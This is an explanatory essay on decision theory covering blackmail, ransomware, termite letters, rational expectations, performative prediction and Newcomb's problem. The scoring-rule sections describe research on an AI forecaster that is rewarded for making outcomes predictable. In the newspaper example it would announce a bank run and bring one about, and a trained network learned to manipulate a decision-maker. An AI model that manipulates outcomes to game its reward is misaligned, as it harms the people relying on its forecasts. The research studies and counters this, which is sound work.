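Newcomb's predictor forecasts a choice that the agent will make, while the blackmailer forecasts how someone would respond to a threat that may never be made. The 2026 Alignment Forum post on pragmatic FDT, a revised version of functional decision theory, calls the first a straight predictor, meaning one that knows what will happen and makes no visible change to the agent's situation in response. It calls the second a counterfactual predictor, because it knows what the agent would do in a situation that may not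 arise. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is also counterfactual, since a traveller who would not pay never gets to town to make the choice.

Newcomb's predictor also has to make a counterfactual prediction if both boxes are transparent, because it must forecast what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars. If it predicts that the agent would take both boxes, it leaves the second box empty, and the agent never sees the million.

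The post compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers learn to make fairer offers because they expect greedy ones to be rejected, even if no rejection ever happens. Likewise, a blackmailer who expects a target to refuse can be deterred from making the threat at all.

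A counterfactual predictor's accuracy is hard to check because its record includes only the cases in which the forecast situation arose. In the model where 30% of people would pay, the blackmailer makes 34 threats per 100 people, and 27 of them succeed. The visible success rate is therefore 79%, although the forecasts are 90% accurate. The record leaves out the 66 people who received no threat, three of whom would have paid.

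Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, discusses a case that specifies only the visible kind of accuracy. A blackmailer threatens one person every year, and the chance that this person would refuse is one in a googol (10^100). Someone choosing a policy instead needs to know how likely a refuser is to be threatened. In the model above, 21% of threats go to refusers, but only 10% of refusers get threats. The difference hardly matters when the odds are one in a googol, but it could reverse the advice when they are realistic.

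### The Bomb case as ransomware

The best-known objection to refusing is based on Bomb, a thought experiment in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, planning to put a bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. She left a note explaining that she had expected Right and so had planted the bomb. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

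FDT recommends taking Left, even though this agent can see the bomb. Agents who follow that policy almost always find no bomb and save $100, so the policy is better on average unless burning to death is as bad as losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

The pragmatic FDT post objects that the note doesn't fit a straight predictor. The predictor has to show the note to the agent whose choice she is forecasting. If she writes it before running the simulation, it can't include the result, and if she writes it afterwards, the simulated agent may have faced a situation without the note. The note is informative only if she forecast how the agent would respond to it, and left both note and bomb for an agent who would then take Right. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by making the boxes transparent and specifying that the predictor forecast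 what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

The post argues that Bomb, read this way, has the structure of a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and leave a note demanding $100. Paying recovers the data, like taking Right, and refusing means a large loss, like taking Left with the bomb inside. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted the attack and faces bad publicity and police attention. The extortionist therefore predicts the company's response and attacks only if the company seems likely to pay. Extortionists almost always leave alone a company that would refuse, but once in a trillion trillion times the prediction is wrong and the company loses its data. The post considers refusal a good policy despite this rare loss.

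Unlike Bomb, the ransomware story gives the predictor a motive. MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no stated interest in the $100, so the story doesn't explain why she would plant bombs for people who take Right. The extortionist collects the money and wants to avoid refusals. The threat is also credible, because the harm has already happened when the note arrives. To carry it out after a refusal, the extortionist only has to keep the decryption key. The company has more reason to doubt the promise to hand over the key after payment than the threat.

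But the comparison supports refusal only when forecasts are accurate enough. If a company would lose $1 million by refusing a demand for $100,000, it should adopt a policy of refusal only when the extortionist's accuracy exceeds 90.9%. No actual extortionist has an error rate as low as the one in Bomb. The story also doesn't apply to attackers who infect as many computers as they can without examining the owners.

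### Once the threat has arrived

Critics of FDT reply that a policy's average results don't matter to someone who already faces the threat. Schwarz imagines a secret that would ruin the agent, and a blackmailer who will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts responses extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the agent is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously pay. Refusers usually escape blackmail, but he considers this irrelevant because the agent is already being blackmailed. He acknowledges that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

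Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, using a case that involves no blackmail. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. On this blogger's reading, FDT recommends that those who wake cut off the leg. But by then they have already been awake for thirty years, so cutting it off can't make their waking any more likely.

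Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if a reliable predictor threatens only payers, it is better to be disposed to refuse a $100 demand than to be disposed to pay. But in this view, a beneficial disposition can lead to an irrational act. A reader of the critique's LessWrong crosspost wondered why an FDT agent couldn't take Left unless there was evidence of a bomb there. In the transparent version of Bomb, an agent with that policy would take Right on seeing a bomb, so the predictor plants one.

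The blackmailer only needs to know whether the victim will pay. Someone who wishes they were the kind of person who refuses, but would pay if threatened, is a good target. So the critics' distinction doesn't change the blackmailer's incentives, and anyone who accepts the distinction has a reason to find a way to become a refuser before a threat arrives.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes resolving, once and for all, to act in whatever way one would have wanted to commit to earlier. It compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early the next day. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, doubts that people can bind themselves like this, because someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. If the commenter is right, an accurate blackmailer will predict that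 most people who make such a resolution will still give in.

According to the reply, people constantly reveal how they make decisions, sometimes by writing long blog posts saying they give in to blackmail. Such an admission is useful to a blackmailer because nobody gains by making it falsely. A public promise to refuse is much weaker evidence, since people who would give in have just as much reason to make one. Another reader of the crosspost suspected that some FDT suporters were similarly insincere about Newcomb's problem, praising one-boxing all their lives while planning to take both boxes when it mattered.

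The two sides also disagree about what counts as doing well. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when they face accurate predictors. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a threat, CDT agents pay and lose $100 in the model above, while refusers lose $1,000. If we also count people who never get a threat, and the blackmailer is 95% accurate, refusers do better, losing $50 on average while payers lose $95.

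Even the wider comparison depends on which predictors exist. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box for anyone who would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and nothing for anyone who would one-box. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* responds that every such case has a mirror image that rewards the opposite disposition, so the two should cancel out.

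That symmetry is less convincing once we consider what predictors stand to gain. A blackmailer who targets payers makes money from them, whereas Schwarz's demon gives away millions for no stated reason. We should therefore expect to meet more predictors who exploit payers than who reward them. But some predictors might profit by hurting refusers. A criminal gang that wants people to fear it could seek out someone known to refuse and carry out its threat in public.

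### A letter about termites

Another predictor makes money from people who follow EDT, without harming or threatening to harm anyone. The page *termite dilemma* describes an excellent predictor who is greedy but known to be completely honest. The owner of an apartment building receives a letter from this predictor saying that either the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 or the building already has termites, but not both. The predictor did not cause the infestation, if there is one, and dealing with it would cost $1 million.

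An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. An owner who follows CDT or FDT keeps the money, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The case is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky objects to the name because the case is not what people normally mean by blackmail.

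*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked on FDT, lists four possible worlds for the case, with or without a letter and with or without termites. If the predictor is always right and writes whenever the statement is true, an owner who would refuse to pay gets the letter only if there are termites, while one who would pay gets it only if there are none. The owner's policy determines when the letter comes but does not affect whether there are termites.

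Suppose 1% of buildings have termites. Both kinds of owner then lose an average of $10,000 to infestations, and those who would pay also lose an average of $990 to the predictor. The predictor's motives affect who actually receives a letter:

| | Building has termites | Building has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner would pay** | Letter would be false | Letter is true and earns $1,000 |
| **Owner would refuse** | Letter is true and earns nothing | Letter would be false |

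An honest predictor who wants only money, and has to pay for postage, would write only to owners who would pay and whose buildings have no termites. Suppose it is always right about termites but misjudges 1% of owners. A refuser then gets a letter only when the predictor has mistaken them for a payer, which means that their building has no termites. An owner who follows EDT and knows how the predictor chooses its recipients will see that refusing is not evidence of termites, and will keep the $1,000. This problem for the predictor is easy to miss in the usual version of the story.

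To keep such owners paying, the predictor must also write to some refusers whose buildings have termites. Suppose it writes to all those it correctly predicts will refuse. Out of 100,000 refusers, 990 with termites then get a letter correctly, and 990 without termites get one by mistake. Since half the refusers who get letters have termites, refusing is strong evidence of termites, and EDT recommends paying. But because termites cost a thousand times as much as the payment, the predictor needs to write to only slightly more than one in 1,000 of the refusers with termites it identifies.

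Each letter to an owner who will never pay loses money, so sending it poses the same problem as carrying out a threat. A predictor that considers each letter separately will not send these letters, and well-informed owners will then stop paying. The scheme works only if the predictor can commit to sending some of them anyway, or if the owners don't understand its motives.

A sender who wants money therefore has different targets for different schemes. Ordinary blackmail with a credible threat works on people who follow CDT or EDT, because once the threat has arrived, paying prevents the harm. The termite letter works only on people who follow EDT. FDT agents are poor targets for both schemes, as long as the blackmailer's forecasts depend on the agents' reasoning and are accurate enough.

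### Blackmailers who commit first

A blackmailer facing people who refuse on principle could ignore all forecasts and threaten everyone. The table gives the average payoffs, with the victim's first, if forecasts are free and perfect and the blackmailer always carries out threats.

| | Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | Blackmailer threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim's policy is to pay** | −$100, $100 | −$100, $100 |
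| **Victim's policy is to refuse** | $0, $0 | −$1,000, −$50 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, victims refuse to pay and the blackmailer threatens only those forecast to give in, so nobody gets a threat. In the other, the blackmailer threatens everyone and victims pay. Victims prefer the first and the blackmailer prefers the second.

As in the commitment game, the equilibrium the blackmailer prefers is less secure when consulting forecasts is free, because even a few possible refusers make the forecasts worth using. The blackmailer can protect that equilibrium by committing to ignore forecasts, most simply by having no way to make them.

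If victims learn of the commitment before settling on a policy, refusing no longer protects them. It costs them $1,000, while paying costs $100. FDT also recommends paying here, since the threat doesn't depend on any model of the victim. Some victims may have already bound themselves to refuse, and each of them costs the blackmailer $50. If everyone would otherwise refuse, committing is profitable as long as more than a third of victims respond by paying.

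Supporters of refusal can answer that a blackmailer should foresee all this and not make the commitment. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, rejects a similar argument about bargaining between advanced AI systems. A commenter on the post suggests that an agent might read its counterpart's source code, see that it will reject a high demand, and therefore ask for less. DiGiovanni replies that the same reasoning works in reverse, because an agent that has committed to a high demand can expect its counterpart to see this and give in. Each side's argument assumes that the other side will adapt.

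DiGiovanni also argues that a commitment brings an advantage only if others observe it and respond. If an agent privately resolves to make only fair demands, it gains nothing from a counterpart that has already committed without seeing that resolution. Insisting on fairness with everyone is also risky if some counterparts may have committed to high demands.

In the blackmail model, suppose a share s of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest have perfect forecasts. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 × s on average and a policy of paying costs $100, so refusing is better only if fewer than one blackmailer in ten ignores forecasts. A victim who can tell the two kinds apart could pay those who ignore forecasts and refuse the others, but a blackmailer who knew this would have even more reason to ignore forecasts.

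Victims could instead refuse often enough to make threatening everyone unprofitable. They would have to refuse more than two thirds of the time, for an average loss of more than $700 each, compared with $100 if they always paid. This makes sense only if blackmailers know about it before they commit and are discouraged from committing. One of MIRI's correspondents in the 2017 exchange suspected that game theorists would answer problems with predictors correctly once someone had specified them in more detail. For blackmail, the missing details include who committed first and what the other side had seen by then. If both commit before either sees the other's choice, the blackmailer loses $50 and the victim loses $1,000.

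## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy: public expectations and announced forecasts

A blackmailer needs accurate forecasts to exploit people. Many other forecasters want to be right simply because they lose money or a reward when they are wrong. For example, workers and employers who agree on wages for the coming year have to guess how much prices will rise.

### The economic Newcomb problem

Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter argued in 1982 that a government faces something like Newcomb's problem when it makes policy for people who anticipate what it will do. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The Minneapolis Fed describes rational expectations as the assumption that people use all available information about the consequences of their decisions and tend not to repeat past mistakes. That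 information includes what they know about government policy.

In Broome's example, which Weber summarises, the government is the agent and the public is the predictor. The government decides whether to expand the money supply after the public has formed its expectations.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Government doesn't expand** | No change (second-best) | Recession (worst) |
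| **Government expands** | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third-best) |

If people expect steady prices, they agree on wages to match. An expansion then raises prices, which makes labour cheaper for employers, so they hire more people. If people expect an expansion, they build higher prices into their wages, and the expansion brings only inflation. If the expansion doesn't come, wages are too high and employers lay people off.

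The ranking is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Expanding corresponds to two-boxing, and a public that expects no expansion corresponds to a full box. Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. The public can work this out, so it expects expansion, and the government ends up with inflation, its third choice.

The public, as the predictor, already has a reason to forecast inflation accurately and act on that forecast. Workers who expect too little inflation lose purchasing power, and those who expect too much may lose work by asking for too high a wage. A Newcomb predictor that pays out its own money may not have the same incentive to be accurate.

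### Kydland and Prescott on commitment

Frydman and his co-authors connected this dilemma to a well-known argument about commitment. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that planning an economy differs from steering a physical system, because people act on what they expect the planners to do. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than the public expected:

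unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. For example, let the natural rate be 5% and λ be 0.5. Suppose the government wants to minimise a loss equal to the unemployment rate plus one eighth of the square of the inflation rate, with both rates in percentage points.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Government's loss |
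|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 4.5 |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5.5 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 6 |

Inflation of 2% is the government's best choice whatever the public expects. Compared with stable prices, it cuts unemployment by one point and adds only 0.5 to the loss from inflation. But if the public forecasts correctly, only the outcomes in the two middle rows are possible. The one with stable prices is better, but a government that always does what is best at the time can't achieve it.

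Kydland and Prescott conclude that a rule forcing policymakers to keep prices stable would be better than leaving them free to choose, even if they are well informed and share the public's aims. With discretion, inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) treats this problem of time consistency as their article's key insight. In game-theoretic terms, a binding rule makes the government the leader. Without one, future policymakers have no incentive to consider how their choices affect what people expect today.

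Some of their examples are less like Newcomb's problem. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the government would rather build dams than let them flood. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Dams are pointless without houses, so building them is not a dominant choice, and the government can see the houses before it decides. The builders are more like a blackmailer who threatens only people likely to pay, because they forecast how the government would respond before they build. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

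### Where the likeness fails

The economic problem has the same ranking of outcomes and order of moves as Newcomb's, but the public may be accurate in a different way. In equilibrium the public is always right, but it only forecasts expansion, so its record doesn't show whether it would have foreseen restraint. If it wouldn't have, a government that held back would get a recession, and EDT would recommend expansion, as CDT does. With the illustrative figures, restraint has the better expected result only if the public's accuracy when the government expands and its accuracy when the government holds back add up to more than 1.5, which means 75% each if they are equal. For a public that always expects expansion, they add up to 1.

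Kydland and Prescott suggest that the public can do better than that. Expectations shift as soon as the administration changes, because people know something about each government's priorities. Their argument needs only partial predictability. A writer on Econlib, by contrast, would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor were 99.999% accurate, and would take one box if it were perfect, reasoning that the choice would then cause the earlier prediction. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't need backward causation, because a law or familiar policy can influence the expectations that follow it.

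The main difference from Newcomb's problem is that a government can causally influence what the public expects. It can adopt a rule before the public forms its expectations. It also makes the same decision repeatedly, so restraint this year can lower the inflation people expect next year. CDT counts both effects and can therefore recommend restraint, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses once, after the predictor has acted.

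### Forecasts that change what they predict

No single worker's forecast noticeably affects government policy, but a forecast that everyone hears may change what people do. Researchers call such forecasts performative. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a student will do.

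Someone who wants to pay a forecaster for accuracy needs a scoring rule, which turns the stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to score higher by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if they always expect to score lower by doing so. A strictly proper rule also rewards knowledge, whereas a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test.

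A common strictly proper rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be the forecast and p the true probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected penalty into two parts:

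expected squared error = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect p, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, and does so by reporting q = p. If the forecast can affect p, the forecaster is also rewarded for making the event more predictable.

This illustration, which is not from a published paper, applies this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose some agents tend to do what others expect of them, so that when the predictor announces a probability q that the agent will two-box, the actual chance of two-boxing is 0.1 + 0.6q.

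| Announced chance of two-boxing | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only an announcement of 25% is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it. But the predictor gets its best score by announcing 0%, even though one agent in ten will then two-box. The inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the error, but the announcement reduces the unpredictable part of the error from 0.1875 to 0.09.

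The predictor pushes agents towards whichever choice it can make more nearly certain, regardless of what they win, so it doesn't always favour one-boxing. If the chance of two-boxing were 0.3 + 0.6q, where q is the announced chance, the self-consistent forecast would be 75%, but the predictor would do best by announcing 100%.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule, including squared error, has cases where a self-consistent forecast exists but another forecast scores better. They also proved that if the way people respond to forecasts varies smoothly and is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome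 a probability of 0 or 1.

The possible error grows with the forecaster's influence. Suppose there are two outcomes, the penalty is the squared error, and raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by half a point. The best-scoring forecast can then be wrong by up to 25 points. In simulations with two and five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10%.

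One of the paper's examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) would match the probability of a run after they are announced. If the AI is scored by squared error, the paper's formula for the readers' response implies that it would do best by announcing that a run is certain. A run would then be 94.6% likely, and the expected error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to bring down a bank that would probably have survived.

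A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in one such model. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule brings the best forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the rewards become very uneven. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on forecasts near two thirds and only a few cents on forecasts near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

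Whether a forecaster exploits its influence also depends on how it makes its forecasts. Suppose the Newcomb predictor announces the share of agents who two-boxed last time and ignores its own effect on them. Starting from 0%, it would announce 10%, then 16%, then 19.6%, and settle at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. The public in the economic Newcomb problem resembles such a market, since each worker has a reason to forecast accurately but too little influence to gain by misleading anyone.

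### What hiding the forecast achieves

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast hidden until the agent has chosen, so the agent can't respond to it and the predictor can no longer reduce its expected error by exaggerating. If 25% of agents two-box whatever the forecast is, the predictor's expected squared error is 0.1875 for an honest forecast of 25% and 0.25 for a forecast of 0%.

Secrecy also ensures that a correct forecast exists, since the agent can't hear the forecast and do the opposite.

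Even if the forecast is kept secret, the predictor may have other ways to influence the choice. It could ask leading questions during its examination, or give every agent an essay in favour of two-boxing beforehand. A predictor that only wants to be right still has a motive to use such methods, because it gains from anything that makes agents more predictable.

A public forecaster's record is also harder to interpret. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers predictions that affect both the people in a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the population negates them, so the record overstates the forecaster's accuracy. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes using interventions to detect whether predictions affect outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, a tester could announce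 randomly chosen forecasts to similar agents and see whether their choices vary with the forecast.

If many agents hear the same forecast, a tester can also correct the score, as Boeken and colleagues do, by estimating how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtracting this from the penalty. This leaves only the forecast's own error, (p − q)². In the illustration above, announcing 0% then has an expected penalty of 0.01 and announcing 25% has none. The predictor no longer gains by making agents more predictable. But in the bank example all three self-consistent forecasts have a penalty of zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer the one that is best for the bank.

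### Forecasts for each possible action

People often want a forecast so that they can act on it, which they can't do if it is hidden. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster gets the best score by announcing exactly 70%, so the patient doesn't get the extra care.

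The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one of the risk with extra care and one of the risk without it. Both can be correct, because each already takes the unit's response into account. But a single forecaster still has a reason to lie. If the forecaster is honest, the unit gives extra care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds it, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected squared error on the other forecast is only 0.09.

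Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike gives a single forecaster the right incentives. Oesterheld and Conitzer later suggested paying the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. That works, but the decision-maker has to put a value on every outcome.

Hudson solves the problem by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is their own score minus the average score of the others, so the game is zero-sum. For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

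In the hospital example, two honest forecasters would lead the unit to provide extra care, and each would get a net score of zero. If one of them instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit believes the other's figure of 20% and provides the care anyway, and the liar's expected score falls 0.5625 behind. If both told this lie, either could gain the same amount by switching to the truth. Making the outcome easier to predict doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally.

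Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. The forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but they may not lose anything by lying. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can produce these incentives.

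The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If one forecaster knew much more than the others about one action, its expected lead in score would be largest when the decision-maker took that action, so it might try to influence the decision. A hospital forecaster with a financial interest in one treatment could also have a motive to do this.

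Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose. When Hudson trained the network on its own accuracy, taking into account how its forecasts influenced the choice, it became most accurate about the action taken. Its average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy about the action taken, average accuracy and the decision-maker's results all kept improving.

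In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. One version made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network. It reduced manipulation faster than just removing the reward for influence did. This result suggests that the method can tolerate small disagreements between forecasts, although both came from a single network.

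### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A forecaster can also mislead by leaving out detail. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a choice between keeping old software and installing an update. The decision-maker assigns a value of 10 to exceeding the target, 9 to meeting it, 5 to a minor failure and 0 to a major one. If the forecaster reports a probability for each of the four outcomes, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the update 7.45. If the forecaster reports only the chances of success and failure, and the decision-maker splits each evenly between its two outcomes, the values become 7.4 and 7.75. The decision-maker then picks the update, even though both forecasts were accurate.

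Hudson and colleagues prove that no general scoring rule can ensure that a single forecaster provides the right amount of detail. In their solution, a first forecaster proposes a list of outcomes and a second may divide them further. The first gets a higher reward for a shorter list, but pays the second a large penalty if the extra detail changes the decision. In equilibrium, the first forecaster provides the shortest list for which further detail would not change the decision.

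They tried this with language models that proposed tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs was better. When just asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 on average. When prompted to act as if it were maximising its reward under these rules, it proposed fewer tests and the judgments were more accurate. After they used the rewards to train eight smaller models, six proposed fewer tests, and only one model's judgments became significantly less accurate.

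When forecasters must supply probabilities as well as a list of outcomes, the theory still assumes that they share the same beliefs. In each experiment the same model played every forecaster, so the results don't show what would happen if one forecaster knew something another didn't.

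## Whether being modelled changes what the agent should choose

Forecasters in hospitals and newsrooms have supervisors who can change how they earn their rewards, but an agent in Newcomb's problem can't change the predictor's. The predictor has already acted, and the agent can only ask whether the predictor's method is a reason to take one box or two.

### Where the method enters the calculation

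Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT as formulas that differ only in whether the probability that the opaque box is full is conditional on the act. They point out that FDT's formula looks just like CDT's, except that FDT counts the forecast among the things the agent's procedure can influence. The predictor doesn't have to run the procedure, as long as the procedure's output somehow influences the forecast.

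Under CDT, the method matters until the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose the predictor detects firm plans and is right 99% of the time. An agent who binds itself to one-box before the examination then gains $979,000 on average. If the predictor looks only at nationality, binding doesn't change the forecast and costs the agent $1,000. After the forecast, binding is worth nothing to a CDT agent under either method.

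Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent would gladly bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but would turn down a binding promise not to smoke, because the promise can't remove a lesion. So the two problems differ even by CDT's own standards, although CDT treats them alike at the moment of choice.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that binding would be wise but denies that it makes one-boxing a rational decision. Someone who has truly bound themselves carries out a plan when the boxes arrive, much as a machine would, and no longer decides anything.

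EDT's recommendation depends on how much the act reveals about the forecast, given everything else the agent knows. An agent who can see into both boxes learns nothing more about the contents from their own choice, so EDT recommends taking both. This has an odd consequence in a case from Isaacs and Levinstein, where experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that they would two-box after looking and that a reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so they pay the dollar, one-box without looking and probably get the million.

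### Four predictors

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, 90% of each group follows its tendency, and the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone English. The predictor is then right 90% of the time. Agents who know all this can tell from their own nationality whether the box is full, so they should take both boxes, which gets a Scot $1,001,000. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend this choice to Scottish and English agents alike.

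EDT and FDT disagree about an orphan who doesn't know where they were born. For this agent, one-boxing is evidence of being Scottish, so EDT values it at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. FDT still recommends taking both boxes, because the orphan's reasoning has no effect on where they were born.

MacAskill considers this a serious problem for FDT. He argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their reasoning, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though one-boxing was supposed to be its advantage. But EDT also recommends two-boxing here to anyone who knows their own nationality. Another of his examples, a predictor who goes by the agent's past actions, is less clear. If those actions came from the same procedure in similar situations, the procedure's output did influence the forecast in the weak sense that Isaacs and Levinstein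 describe.

The predictor could also be a shrewd human judge who talks to people and guesses what they will do. If she picks up only an inclination that the agent can also feel, the agent's final choice gives the agent no further evidence about her guess, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. This argument is the "tickle defence" of EDT, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells, and its supporters think it leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem generally. It is less convincing if the judge can also tell who will change their mind, since the agent can't yet feel an inclination that will form only later.

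FDT's recommendation depends on where the judge's accuracy comes from. Suppose she is right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. If she predicts by following how people reason, one-boxing is worth $600,000 under FDT and two-boxing $401,000. If she goes by accents and shoes, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out a forerunner of FDT, insists that the argument requires no minimum level of influence and that even a dependence of 0.0001 should enter the calculation. With Newcomb's prizes, though, a dependence that small is worth only $100, which is less than the visible $1,000, so the agent should still take both boxes.

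If the predictor fully simulates the agent, EDT and FDT recommend taking one box. CDT recommends taking two, but may recommend one to an agent who can't tell whether they are the simulation. Let s be the probability that the agent is the simulation, and suppose a simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings. One-boxing in the simulation causes the real box to be full, a gain of $1,000,000, while one-boxing in reality costs $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), that is, when s is above roughly one in a thousand.

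If the agent can tell when it is being simulated, FDT recommends one-boxing in the simulation and two-boxing in reality, which earns the agent $1,001,000. The predictor would then be wrong about every such agent. If it cares about its record and finds out that agents can detect the simulation, it will hide the signs of simulation or stop trusting the result.

| Predictor | CDT, after the forecast | EDT | FDT |
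|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Both boxes | Both, if the agent knows their nationality | Both boxes |
| Shrewd human judge | Both boxes | One, unless the agent can feel whatever she picks up | One, if enough of her accuracy comes from following the agent's reasoning |
| Full simulator | Both, if the agent is sure of being real | One box | One box |
| Simulator the agent can detect | Both in reality | Both in reality, if the choice there reveals nothing about the simulation | One when simulated, both in reality |

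### Pragmatic FDT, step by step

FDT requires an agent to work out what would happen if a fixed procedure had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do that. It also requires a way to tell whether two physical processes are running the same procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, but different things if it has the same meaning as here.

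Pragmatic FDT, the 2026 revision, doesn't try to settle what the foreign calculator is really computing. It treats two processes as equivalent if someone can write down a relabelling that turns the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other, and for the calculators the relabelling is to add or remove a minus sign. The agent then decides in four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is the default.
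2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match the agent's own decision-making under some relabelling.
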